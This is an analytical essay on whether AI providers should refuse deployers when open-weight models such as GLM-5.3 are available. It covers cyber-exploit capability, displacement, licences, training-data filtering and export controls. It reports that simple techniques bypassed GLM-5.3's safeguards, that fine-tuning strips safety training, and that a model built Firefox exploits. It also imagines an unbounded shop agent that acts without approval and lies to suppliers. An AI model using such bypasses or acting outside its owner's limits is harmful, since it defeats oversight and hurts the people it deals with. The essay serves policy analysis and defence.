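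They also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated misuse attempts. Simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at the 64% rate, GLM-5.3's safeguards would hardly slow a persistent user, because at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a commercial interest in these findings. But CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model on practice security tasks. In Z.ai's own results, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which is closer to what worried Anthropic.

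Z.ai said it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics quoted by Baptista and Chen replied that such measures become harder to enforce after people download the model. Both claims can be true because the screening and monitoring work only on Z.ai's own service.

The report also revived an argument over whether developers should publish such models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants the US to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so both sides have money at stake. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued for open models on grounds other than cybersecurity, saying they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can help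 defenders.

Lambert objected to the wider alarm, seeing little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert argued that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. After the wave of vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Public evidence of attacks can lag behind them by months, so seeing little of it in the first month only weakly supported Lambert's view.

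### Epoch AI's Firefox study

Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build six working exploits from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Lambert quotes the researchers' description of one exploit, a website that could take files from a Firefox user's computer as soon as the user visited it.

For $1,000, a deployer could rent the eight-H200 server for a little under a day. That price would put off some hobbyists but not a criminal group with any income. Since neither access to a capable model nor its cost would be much of a barrier on this task, a provider that refused a criminal would have to rely on the criminal's lack of skill or interest.

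The study covered only the exploit, which is one step of an attack. As Lambert points out, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the website. The exploit would also lose most of its value once users installed the update. Epoch's researchers knew how to set up such work, so an unskilled criminal might have spent far more than $1,000 or failed.

### States

States need a provider's approval least. In 2025, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to be able to build their own AI models for attacks, while other groups would use whatever was available, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Mishcon de Reya made a similar assessment in 2026 and added that such states could also adapt existing models.

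An intelligence service also has a reason to self-host even if no provider has refused it, because a foreign provider could read its plans. Less capable states can download the same weights as everyone else. Vetting can still deny a state the abilities that only the newest closed models have, unless the state can steal the weights or get access through a company that looks harmless.

### How many people gave up?

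Nearly all of this evidence comes from actual attacks or researchers' tests. Someone who gives up after a refusal causes no incident for the NCSC to count. The provider knows whom it refused but usually can't see what they did next.

The number of attacks made with open-weight models doesn't show how many criminals vetting stops. Suppose investigators found 1,000 criminals using open-weight models after closed providers had refused them. If the providers had refused 1,000 criminals in total, all of them switched and vetting stopped nobody. If the providers had refused 10,000, nine out of ten gave up or went somewhere else. The number of attacks would be the same in both cases. Many criminals using open models may also never have applied to a closed provider, and counting them as refused would make vetting look less effective than it is.

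A provider could measure deterrence by comparing applicants it narrowly refused with similar ones it narrowly accepted, following both groups for several months. Inference hosts could help by checking whether banned customers had opened accounts with them. The study would still miss people who self-host, including the most determined ones, so it would tend to overstate how many gave up.

### An unbounded agent against a better model

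Honest firms may also lose business to an unbounded agent. Suppose a shop owner who was refused by a provider runs the profit-seeking agent on an open-weight model, while a competitor uses a bounded agent on a better closed model. The unbounded agent can act faster because it never has to wait for approval. If it takes business from the competitor, the competitor will be tempted to remove its own agent's limits.

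The difference between models on individual pieces of work can be large or small. In *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 on AA-Briefcase, a test of producing business documents such as spreadsheets and memos, while Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,587. On the usual scale for such ratings, a judge would prefer GLM-5.2's document to Opus 4.8's about 37% of the time and to Fable's about 14% of the time. GLM-5.3 came closer to Fable on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. It ranked second, with an average rank of 4.5 against Fable's 2.9, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

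Neither test puts an agent in charge of a business, so the rest of this comparison is reasoning with illustrative numbers. It uses the time horizons from the four-month lag, 12.5 hours for the open model and 27 hours for the closed one. It also assumes that a model with horizon *h* has an h / (h + t) probability of completing a job that would take a human expert *t* hours. The probability is 50% when the job is as long as the horizon, which matches METR's definition of a time horizon.

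| Length of job | Open model succeeds | Closed model succeeds | Jobs the open model must attempt for each one by the closed model | Costliest failure at which the open model breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 86% | 93% | 1.1 | 6.3 times the gain from a success |
| 12.5 hours | 50% | 68% | 1.4 | 1.0 times |
| 27 hours | 32% | 50% | 1.6 | 0.5 times |
| 100 hours | 11% | 21% | 1.9 | 0.1 times |

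The fourth column gives the number of attempts the open model needs to complete as many jobs as the closed model if failures carry no penalty. An agent that never stops could easily make twice as many attempts, so by this measure alone it would complete more jobs at every length in the table, as long as there was enough work.

The cost of failure can reverse this. If a completed 27-hour job earns $1,000 and a failed one costs $600, the closed model averages a profit of $200 per job and the open model averages a loss of about $94. Working day and night would then only make the unbounded agent lose money faster. On two-hour jobs with the same ratio of gain to loss, both models make money, and the open one needs only slightly more jobs to earn as much as the closed one.

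A deployer can also run a cheap model again if software can catch the failure before it does any damage. Two independent attempts by the open model at a 27-hour job would succeed at least once about 53% of the time, slightly more often than one attempt by the closed model. In UK AISI's cost comparison, two tasks on GLM-5.2 cost $12.24 and one on Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Those were cybersecurity tasks, so the prices are only a rough guide. Retries don't help when the agent makes a bad promise to a supplier, because it may not recognise the mistake until the supplier complains.

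The unbounded agent therefore has its best chance in work that consists of many short jobs, where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Listing products, adjusting prices and writing advertisements might qualify. Criminals have a similar advantage in mass attacks, because the agent's mistakes mostly harm their victims. A better closed model on a fixed budget should do well in long projects and in negotiations, where one failure can undo several successes.

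Reinvestment gives the unbounded agent less of an advantage than it may seem to. If it started with a monthly profit of $2,400 and reinvested well enough to increase this by 5% a month, it would overtake a bounded agent with a steady $4,000 after 11 months. But the bounded agent's owner can also reinvest by approving a larger budget each month, so the limits would only delay reinvestment until the owner approves it. A few days' delay would matter little to a mug shop, though it could be decisive for an agent that trades shares.

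The unbounded agent can also make a mistake large enough to close its owner's shop. A budget of $2,000 per batch of orders would keep most such mistakes small. If 100 shops ran the agent without a budget, and each had a 3% chance of such a mistake every month, about 48 would still be open after two years. Even so, competitors might copy the survivors without noticing the 52 that had failed.

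## Does refusing a deployer make matters worse?

Refusing a deployer makes matters worse if the deployer moves to a model that nobody monitors and does more harm there than the provider would have allowed. This probably happens with a few determined deployers. Refusals are less likely to increase harm overall, because many refused deployers give up, and most of those who move would save money by using an inference host, which can still see what an agent does.

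### The displacement argument

The case against refusing a deployer has three premises: refused deployers switch to another model, they run it where nobody monitors them, and they would have done less harm if the provider had accepted and monitored them. If all three are true, refusal results in much the same agent running without monitoring.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument, but it is about governments that restrict open-weight models rather than providers that refuse customers. Gomes expects that if a government closes off access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI in secret, countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will shift to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would then move from places that someone can partly audit to places with very little oversight.

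Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may cancel the gain. If a government also offered monitored cloud services and subsidised access, more of the activity would stay where someone could audit it, though people who wanted to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes's preferred solution is to build checks into the chips that run the models.

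A provider that agrees to serve the online shop's profit-seeking agent with a monthly cap, instead of closing the shop's account, gives the owner an alternative. By Gomes's reasoning, this makes the owner more likely to stay.

### Do refused deployers move?

Gomes offers two main pieces of evidence that people get around restrictions. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, or roughly 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

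Neither figure shows how many people gave up. Smugglers can make large profits, and employees can get around a ban by opening a web page, so both have unusually good reasons to try. A refused shop owner has a weaker motive than a smuggler and more work to do than an employee. Of the deployers whose cases became public, only Hugging Face clearly finished its work using an open-weight model that it ran itself.

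Some deployers would also have switched to open-weight models without being refused. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already leaving expensive models for cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out in July. Counting those switches as effects of refusals would make refusals look more harmful than they are.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) compares this premise to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns anyway, and MacCarthy thinks outlawing dangerous open models would likewise make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. But a refusal is a much weaker obstacle than a law, because the deployer can switch to an open model without breaking any rule. So MacCarthy's reply applies mainly to refused deployers who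 didn't want the agent very much.

### Do they go where nobody monitors them?

Gartner's survey supports this premise less than it does the previous one. The prohibited tools were presumably mostly chatbots run by companies such as OpenAI, so the employees escaped their employer's monitoring but not the provider's. A deployer who buys hosted access to an open model can similarly be monitored by the host, and most deployers have a reason to use a host because self-hosting is expensive.

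However, a host may not look, and a foreign one may not tell the owner's government what it finds. Self-hosting also appeals most to people with something to hide. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that self-hosting leaves logging and monitoring to the deployer, and a fraudster has good reasons not to keep records. The premise is probably false for most deployers who move, but true for many of the most dangerous ones.

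### Would monitored use have been safer?

Refusing deployers can reduce total harm even if some of them go on to do more. Suppose 100 applicants would each do $5,000 of harm under a provider's monitoring, for a total of $500,000. The provider refuses them all. Forty give up, 45 use an open-weight model through a hosting company and do $6,000 of harm each, and 15 run one themselves and do $9,000 each. Total harm is then $405,000, so refusing them was the better choice.

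If only ten deployers give up, while 60 use a host and 30 self-host, the total rises to $630,000 and the refusals make matters worse. The displacement argument can therefore hold for one group of deployers but not another.

Providers don't always closely monitor their own services either. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI says it may limit access to its more permissive cybersecurity models where it can't see much, for example when a customer's data isn't retained or when the customer connects through another company's platform. Gomes also cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's own customisation service to undermine the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. That model is old, but the result shows that a customer's use of a closed model isn't safe just because it passes through the provider's servers.

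With the shop's agent, accepting the owner would mainly preserve the provider's power to cut the agent off later.

### Reasons to refuse anyway

One reply to the displacement argument is that many refused deployers don't switch to open-weight models. This reply gets weaker as open models improve, but it doesn't fail completely, because careless users and large firms often don't switch, for reasons unrelated to the capability gap between open and closed models.

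Another reply is that refusal gains time even if every deployer eventually moves to open-weight models. This time is Toner's adaptation buffer. AISI and OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* both urge defenders to use the limited time they have.

That window can be short. Willison quotes Anthropic's results on 100 tasks in which a model tries to exploit a flaw to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while the earlier Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Withholding this ability from the public had given defenders about five months. If open models matched closed ones, the delay would disappear and this reply would fail.

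A provider may also refuse because it doesn't want to take part in harm that it can't prevent. Suppose it learns that the shop's agent is lying to suppliers, and knows that the owner will switch to GLM-5.2 the same day if it refuses service. The suppliers may lose as much money either way, but by refusing, the provider stops selling the tool used to cheat them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) applies the medical principle of doing no harm to hacking tools. On that principle, a developer should withhold a tool that helps attackers significantly more than defenders. The paper notes that this conflicts with a hacker tradition of publishing tools to force defenders to act.

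This reply would hold even if the best open model were better than any closed one. But it concerns the provider's conduct, so it won't persuade someone who cares only about the total harm. The provider also needs good grounds for expecting harm, so the reply gives much stronger support for refusing a known fraudster than for refusing an unbounded agent.

Vetting would be pointless if providers accepted everyone who might otherwise use an open model, because any applicant can threaten to use one. The threat would be most believable from organised criminals and others with good alternatives, so providers would end up being most lenient with them. A provider's conditions also work only if it is prepared to refuse people who reject them.

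A provider can't run meaningful checks without sometimes refusing a deployer, however close open-weight models come to its own. But its leverage shrinks as they catch up. Latitude had little choice but to filter AI Dungeon in 2021, whereas a game company today could refuse to add filters and download an open-weight model instead.

### Defenders and researchers shut out

People who think refusals backfire often add that vetting excludes legitimate users. Although a deployer who can easily switch to an open-weight model isn't really excluded, both complaints can be true if criminals switch quickly and hospitals don't, as in Commey's illustrative figures. Vetting would then be least effective against the people it was meant to stop.

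The usual example is Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* calls this a problem of control, because the company had the evidence but needed a provider's permission to analyse it with a closed model. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, wants the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with strong cyber capabilities, and warns that weakened US models would send defenders to Chinese ones. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, adds that if the US had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had refused to help.

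Governments have made a similar mistake before. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, extended it to software for breaking into computers. Happe and colleagues explain that the controls hindered routine security work, such as telling researchers abroad about vulnerabilities or paying them for finding flaws. After researchers and companies objected, the US declined to adopt the rules as written, and the member countries narrowed them. The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 met similar opposition. According to The Next Web, about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter three days after the shutdown demanding that the government reverse the order.

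AI researchers have complained too. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes resentment of Anthropic's "silent safeguards on AI researchers", and says Z.ai seemed keen to exploit that resentment when it released GLM-5.2. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because researchers can study and modify open models more freely.

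The companies and safety groups disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun earlier that year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. In *The Defender's Window*, he warned that open models were only a few months behind and that the next one would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identifies that model as GLM-5.3. Brockman didn't call for a ban, and mostly urged organisations to repair their systems while they had time. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol had found 13 issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour.

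Clem Delangue of Hugging Face publicly agreed with Brockman but wanted defenders to get stronger tools through open models as well as APIs. He thinks the real danger is an "asymmetry of power" between attackers and defenders. He also argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, according to The Next Web. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Brockman's example of a website and Papadatos's of a hospital are probably both realistic. An owner who can repair a small site in an hour gains a lot from a capable model, but a hospital may know exactly what is wrong with its old equipment and still need months to replace it. Hugging Face's experience supports Delangue's view on investigating attacks, but it is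 little evidence of how quickly other organisations can prevent them.

### Power in a few companies

If only a few companies have the best models, they can decide who uses them by refusing deployers. In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an industry letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The letter had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined a little later, and that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline.

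Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates "single points of failure". It says open models let customers keep control of their data and let many researchers look for weaknesses. It admits that nobody can take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. It doesn't ask closed providers to accept more customers, so a company could sign it and still refuse deployers, as OpenAI does.

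Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposed barring US businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. That is close to the displacement argument, since such a ban would restrict law-abiding users without stopping dangerous ones. But Amodei thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them, and he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models of either kind.

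Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims about defenders. He fears that in biology a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop. He wants tests to settle such questions before a model is released.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors. Closed providers would benefit from restrictions on open models. But Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected his own company, which counts somewhat against the accusation. Mandatory tests could still burden small developers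 more than large ones, though Amodei would exempt less capable models.

OpenAI's position is less definite. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the company sees open source as a way to widen access, but within a national framework that it hasn't described in detail.

Elizabeth Seger has argued that open models keep power from concentrating, and has also worked on their risks. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines risks and benefits, along with other ways to achieve the aims of open source. Seger also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) with researchers from UK AISI and Hugging Face. Someone who values open models mainly because they spread power could accept other arrangements that do the same.

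The concern extends to whole countries. Gomes cites 2024 research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs available. Organisations elsewhere must either run small models on ordinary servers or send their data abroad. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a US retreat from open models would worsen the risks, because Chinese models would keep spreading in other countries. Hedlin wants the US to develop safer open models instead.

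Open-weight models limit both a provider's power and its vetting, because a deployer it refuses can use one of them instead. An honest shop owner refused by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could still run the business on GLM-5.2. As open models catch up, a provider's refusal excludes people less, which weakens the complaint that vetting shuts people out. Banning open models also becomes harder to justify, because a ban would take away an increasingly capable alternative.

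### Degrees of access

Providers can also give different customers different levels of access. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest capabilities to a few organisations. Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, has two tiers above ordinary access. The table draws on OpenAI's description of default access to GPT-5.5 and, for the later tiers, on TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* and UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*.

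| Access | Intended for | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All customers | Reviewing code for weaknesses and repairing them |
| Daybreak Blue | Most defenders, after approval | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins |
| Daybreak Red | Trusted partners | Authorised test attacks, checking whether exploits work |

OpenAI decides on a request by considering the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved customers must still follow its usage policies.

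Blue is meant for work like Hugging Face's investigation. With that access, the company might have stayed on a closed model, where the provider could still see its activity. But a defender in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval, and Brockman advises organisations to apply beforehand. A small clinic may not know that it should, and it will find it harder than a security company to show that it strengthens cybersecurity for others. The provider also still decides whom to trust, so graded access reduces exclusion but does little about the concentration of power.

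Developers of open models can give different users different levels of access only until they publish the weights. For GLM-5.3, that period lasted two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose making release depend on credible evidence that the developer can manage a model's risks. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

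OpenAI's tiers depend on who the customer is and what the work is for, so they wouldn't catch the shop's profit-seeking agent, whose owner has a real name and a lawful business. A provider could instead grade access by the limits on the agent. It might start the shop on a low monthly token cap and raise the cap once the owner had set an end date and named someone who could stop the agent at any hour. The provider couldn't verify everything the owner said, but it would control the cap. The owner would have little reason to accept a very tight cap, though, when hosted GLM-5.2 costs about $1,380 a month. Graded access keeps such a deployer only while the restricted closed model is worth more to them than the best open one.

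## Who else can set limits once the weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, hosting companies, banks and governments can still limit agents that use the model, but few of them can see an agent's goal. Existing and proposed rules mostly restrict who may sell or export a model, or make somebody pay for harm afterwards. A bank's spending limit, by contrast, applies before harm occurs and works whichever model the agent uses.

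The table lists the parties connected to the online shop's profit-seeking agent, from the developer of its model to the people who deal with it. The last column is a judgement of what each party could do, which is often more than it does now.

| Party | What it can see of the agent's goal | What it can stop | Could it require limits in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Nothing, since the agent doesn't exist yet | Publication of the weights | Only through a licence |
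| Developer, after release | Nothing, if the deployer self-hosts | Its own hosted service | Hardly |
| Inference host | The text the agent sends | Access to the host's copy of the model | Yes, for its customers |
| Cloud company | The customer's name, bills and machine use | The rented machine | Yes, on running time |
| Export authority | Little or nothing | Shipments of chips and transfers of unpublished weights | Hardly |
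| Bank | Payments | Payments | Yes, on spending |
| Legislature | Nothing directly | Whatever it makes illegal | Yes |
| Court | Whatever the evidence shows | The owner's conduct | Mostly only after harm |

### GLM-5.3's delayed release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, as Axios reported, said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. It published the weights 11 days later, on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

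Z.ai writes on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that its hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last stage of training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which has the same base. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding security flaws but hadn't intended such a large improvement in exploiting them. A developer may therefore discover a dangerous ability only when training is nearly over, and its last chance to do anything about it is before it publishes the weights.

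While Z.ai held the weights back, it had the same powers as a closed provider over anyone who used the model through its API, and it could still have decided not to publish them. But it could learn nothing about the goals of agents people would later build on the downloaded weights. The delay was also short for defenders. A security partner might repair its own products in 11 days, but a hospital group that needs ten months to replace its software would barely have started.

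Even so, Z.ai did more than developers had usually reported. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and found no mention of a staged release. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them.

A developer could go further and keep part of the model on its own servers while users run the rest. It could then still shut off the shop's agent, which couldn't run without the missing part. Casper and colleagues point out that constant communication between the machines slows such a model, and that nobody knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing part of a large one. Such a model also wouldn't be open-weight in the usual sense. A deployer refused by a closed provider would probably prefer a competitor's complete weights.

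### What the licences of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 require

A licence can impose conditions on people who download a model. GLM-5.3's licence is almost identical to the permissive MIT licence, but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model and let customers control its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, uses the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as GLM-5.3.

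The condition leaves out nearly every deployer. As noze explains, it doesn't apply to companies that build the model into a product for end users or only pass requests to another company's servers. If the online shop had revenue of $500,000 a year, its revenue would have to grow 20,000-fold to reach the threshold, and it would still be exempt because it sells mugs and doesn't host models for others. Only some of the largest technology companies both host models for others and earn that much. A deployer who disliked the rules at one of them could use a smaller host.

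Kimi K3's licence affects far more hosts. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause requiring hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. For the earlier Kimi K2, Moonshot only required very large products to display the model's name. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

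| Who uses the model | Extra condition for GLM-5.3 | Extra condition for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A shop that runs its own agent | None | None |
| A host with revenue of $5 million a year | None | None |
| A host with revenue of $200 million a year | None | Agreement with Moonshot |
| A cloud company with revenue of $50 billion a year | Security review by Z.ai | Agreement with Moonshot |

Moonshot could use these agreements to make hosts check their customers, for example by requiring them to ask whether an agent has a budget and an end date. There is little sign that it wants to. When the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, which suggests that the agreements are more about revenue than safety.

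Both companies would also struggle to enforce a licence against a deployer who self-hosts. They can't see who is running the weights, and a criminal won't worry about breaching a contract. Copies also spread quickly. Within about a week of GLM-5.3's release, other people had published several compressed versions, and one set had about 75,000 downloads.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

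Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. Before training, they use software to score the documents for dangerous content and remove those with the highest scores. A deployer who later removes the model's refusals gains less, because the model doesn't know the answers.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore what the developer removed. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have done much worse. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers usually undo them within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and even the best last only several hundred.

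In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering also varies in effectiveness. OpenAI's filtering for its open-weight gpt-oss models was ineffective, and developers disclose too little about their methods for anyone to be sure why.

Developers may get better results by also suppressing a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on all the text.

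The largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens to restore the knowledge, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone, so suppression made restoring it about 20 times harder. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression made this only three times harder, so the method seems to work better as models grow. It did some damage to knowledge of biology, the nearest subject to medicine, but little to general knowledge.

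Restoring the knowledge in the largest model still took only about 0.01% as much text as its original training, which used roughly 20 billion tokens. GLM-5.3 has more than 700 times as many parameters as that model, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at that size.

The 2.09 million tokens in this experiment and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* are not comparable, because the two projects used different subjects, models and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a wider "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field. To address this, it tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Developers rarely publish such tests. Of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined, six had documentation that at least mentioned selecting data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with tests of adversarial fine-tuning, and none mentioned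 training designed to resist it.

Filtering training data has mostly worked for whole fields of science. It hasn't produced lasting results for a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, and it may work poorly for hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also discusses Evo 2, a specialised biological model. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, but earlier researchers found that fine-tuning on those genomes could improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

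Agents are also harder to limit because they can look things up. A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if it can read the right textbook or paper. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard against this that also survives tampering. They add that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training data could be harder.

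Filtering training data could make an unbounded agent less dangerous but couldn't make it bounded. A developer might stop the shop's agent from learning how to make a toxin, but removing its knowledge of how to buy stock, set prices and reinvest profits would make the model useless for business. The agent needs only that knowledge to keep trading indefinitely.

### Inference hosts and cloud companies

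Once the weights are public, an inference host is the first company that could ask a deployer about an agent's goal and read its instructions. But the host's terms may barely address either. Databricks, for example, forbids customers to use its hosted Kimi models to build competing AI products or to remove ownership notices from the models. Both rules protect Moonshot's business, and neither would prevent a customer from deploying an agent with no set budget or end date.

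Even if one host wanted to refuse unbounded agents, their owners could turn to its competitors. Suppose seven hosts offer Kimi K3 and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing the shop's owner. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, so the owner would still find a host nearly four times out of five. If the hosts shared their decisions, a single refusal could shut the owner out everywhere, but a single mistaken refusal could also shut out an honest business.

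Governments could require hosts and cloud companies to identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would help investigators find the person behind a rented server, but wouldn't show what the server was for. The reporting requirement would miss most agents, because their owners run an existing model instead of training a new one.

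Identity checks would be more useful if hosts also asked about the agent. A host could ask the customer for the agent's spending limit and compare the answer with the agent's instructions. A cloud company that rents out only the machine couldn't make that comparison, but it could easily end each rental after, say, 30 days unless a person renewed it. That would stop a forgotten agent even if nobody understood what it was doing.

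### Where export controls can work

Export controls work only while someone still needs a government's permission to send the item. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still reduce the risks, though "only at the right chokepoints", meaning the places a technology has to pass through to reach its users.

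A government can restrict access to a closed model through the company that controls it. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, the order took effect quickly because Anthropic alone controlled both models. No company could have carried out such an order for GLM-5.2, because people were running their own copies.

Governments could also control weights that developers haven't published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. Gomes explains that the rule exempted every model whose weights were public, along with closed models less powerful than the best open one. Improvements in open models would therefore have exempted more closed models. Officials accepted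 this, writing that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

The exemption could also have encouraged developers to publish their weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that an advanced model trained on US-controlled chips would have come under the rule unless its developer made the weights public. Countries in the rule's middle tier, with restricted access to American technology, would have had a reason to turn to open models.

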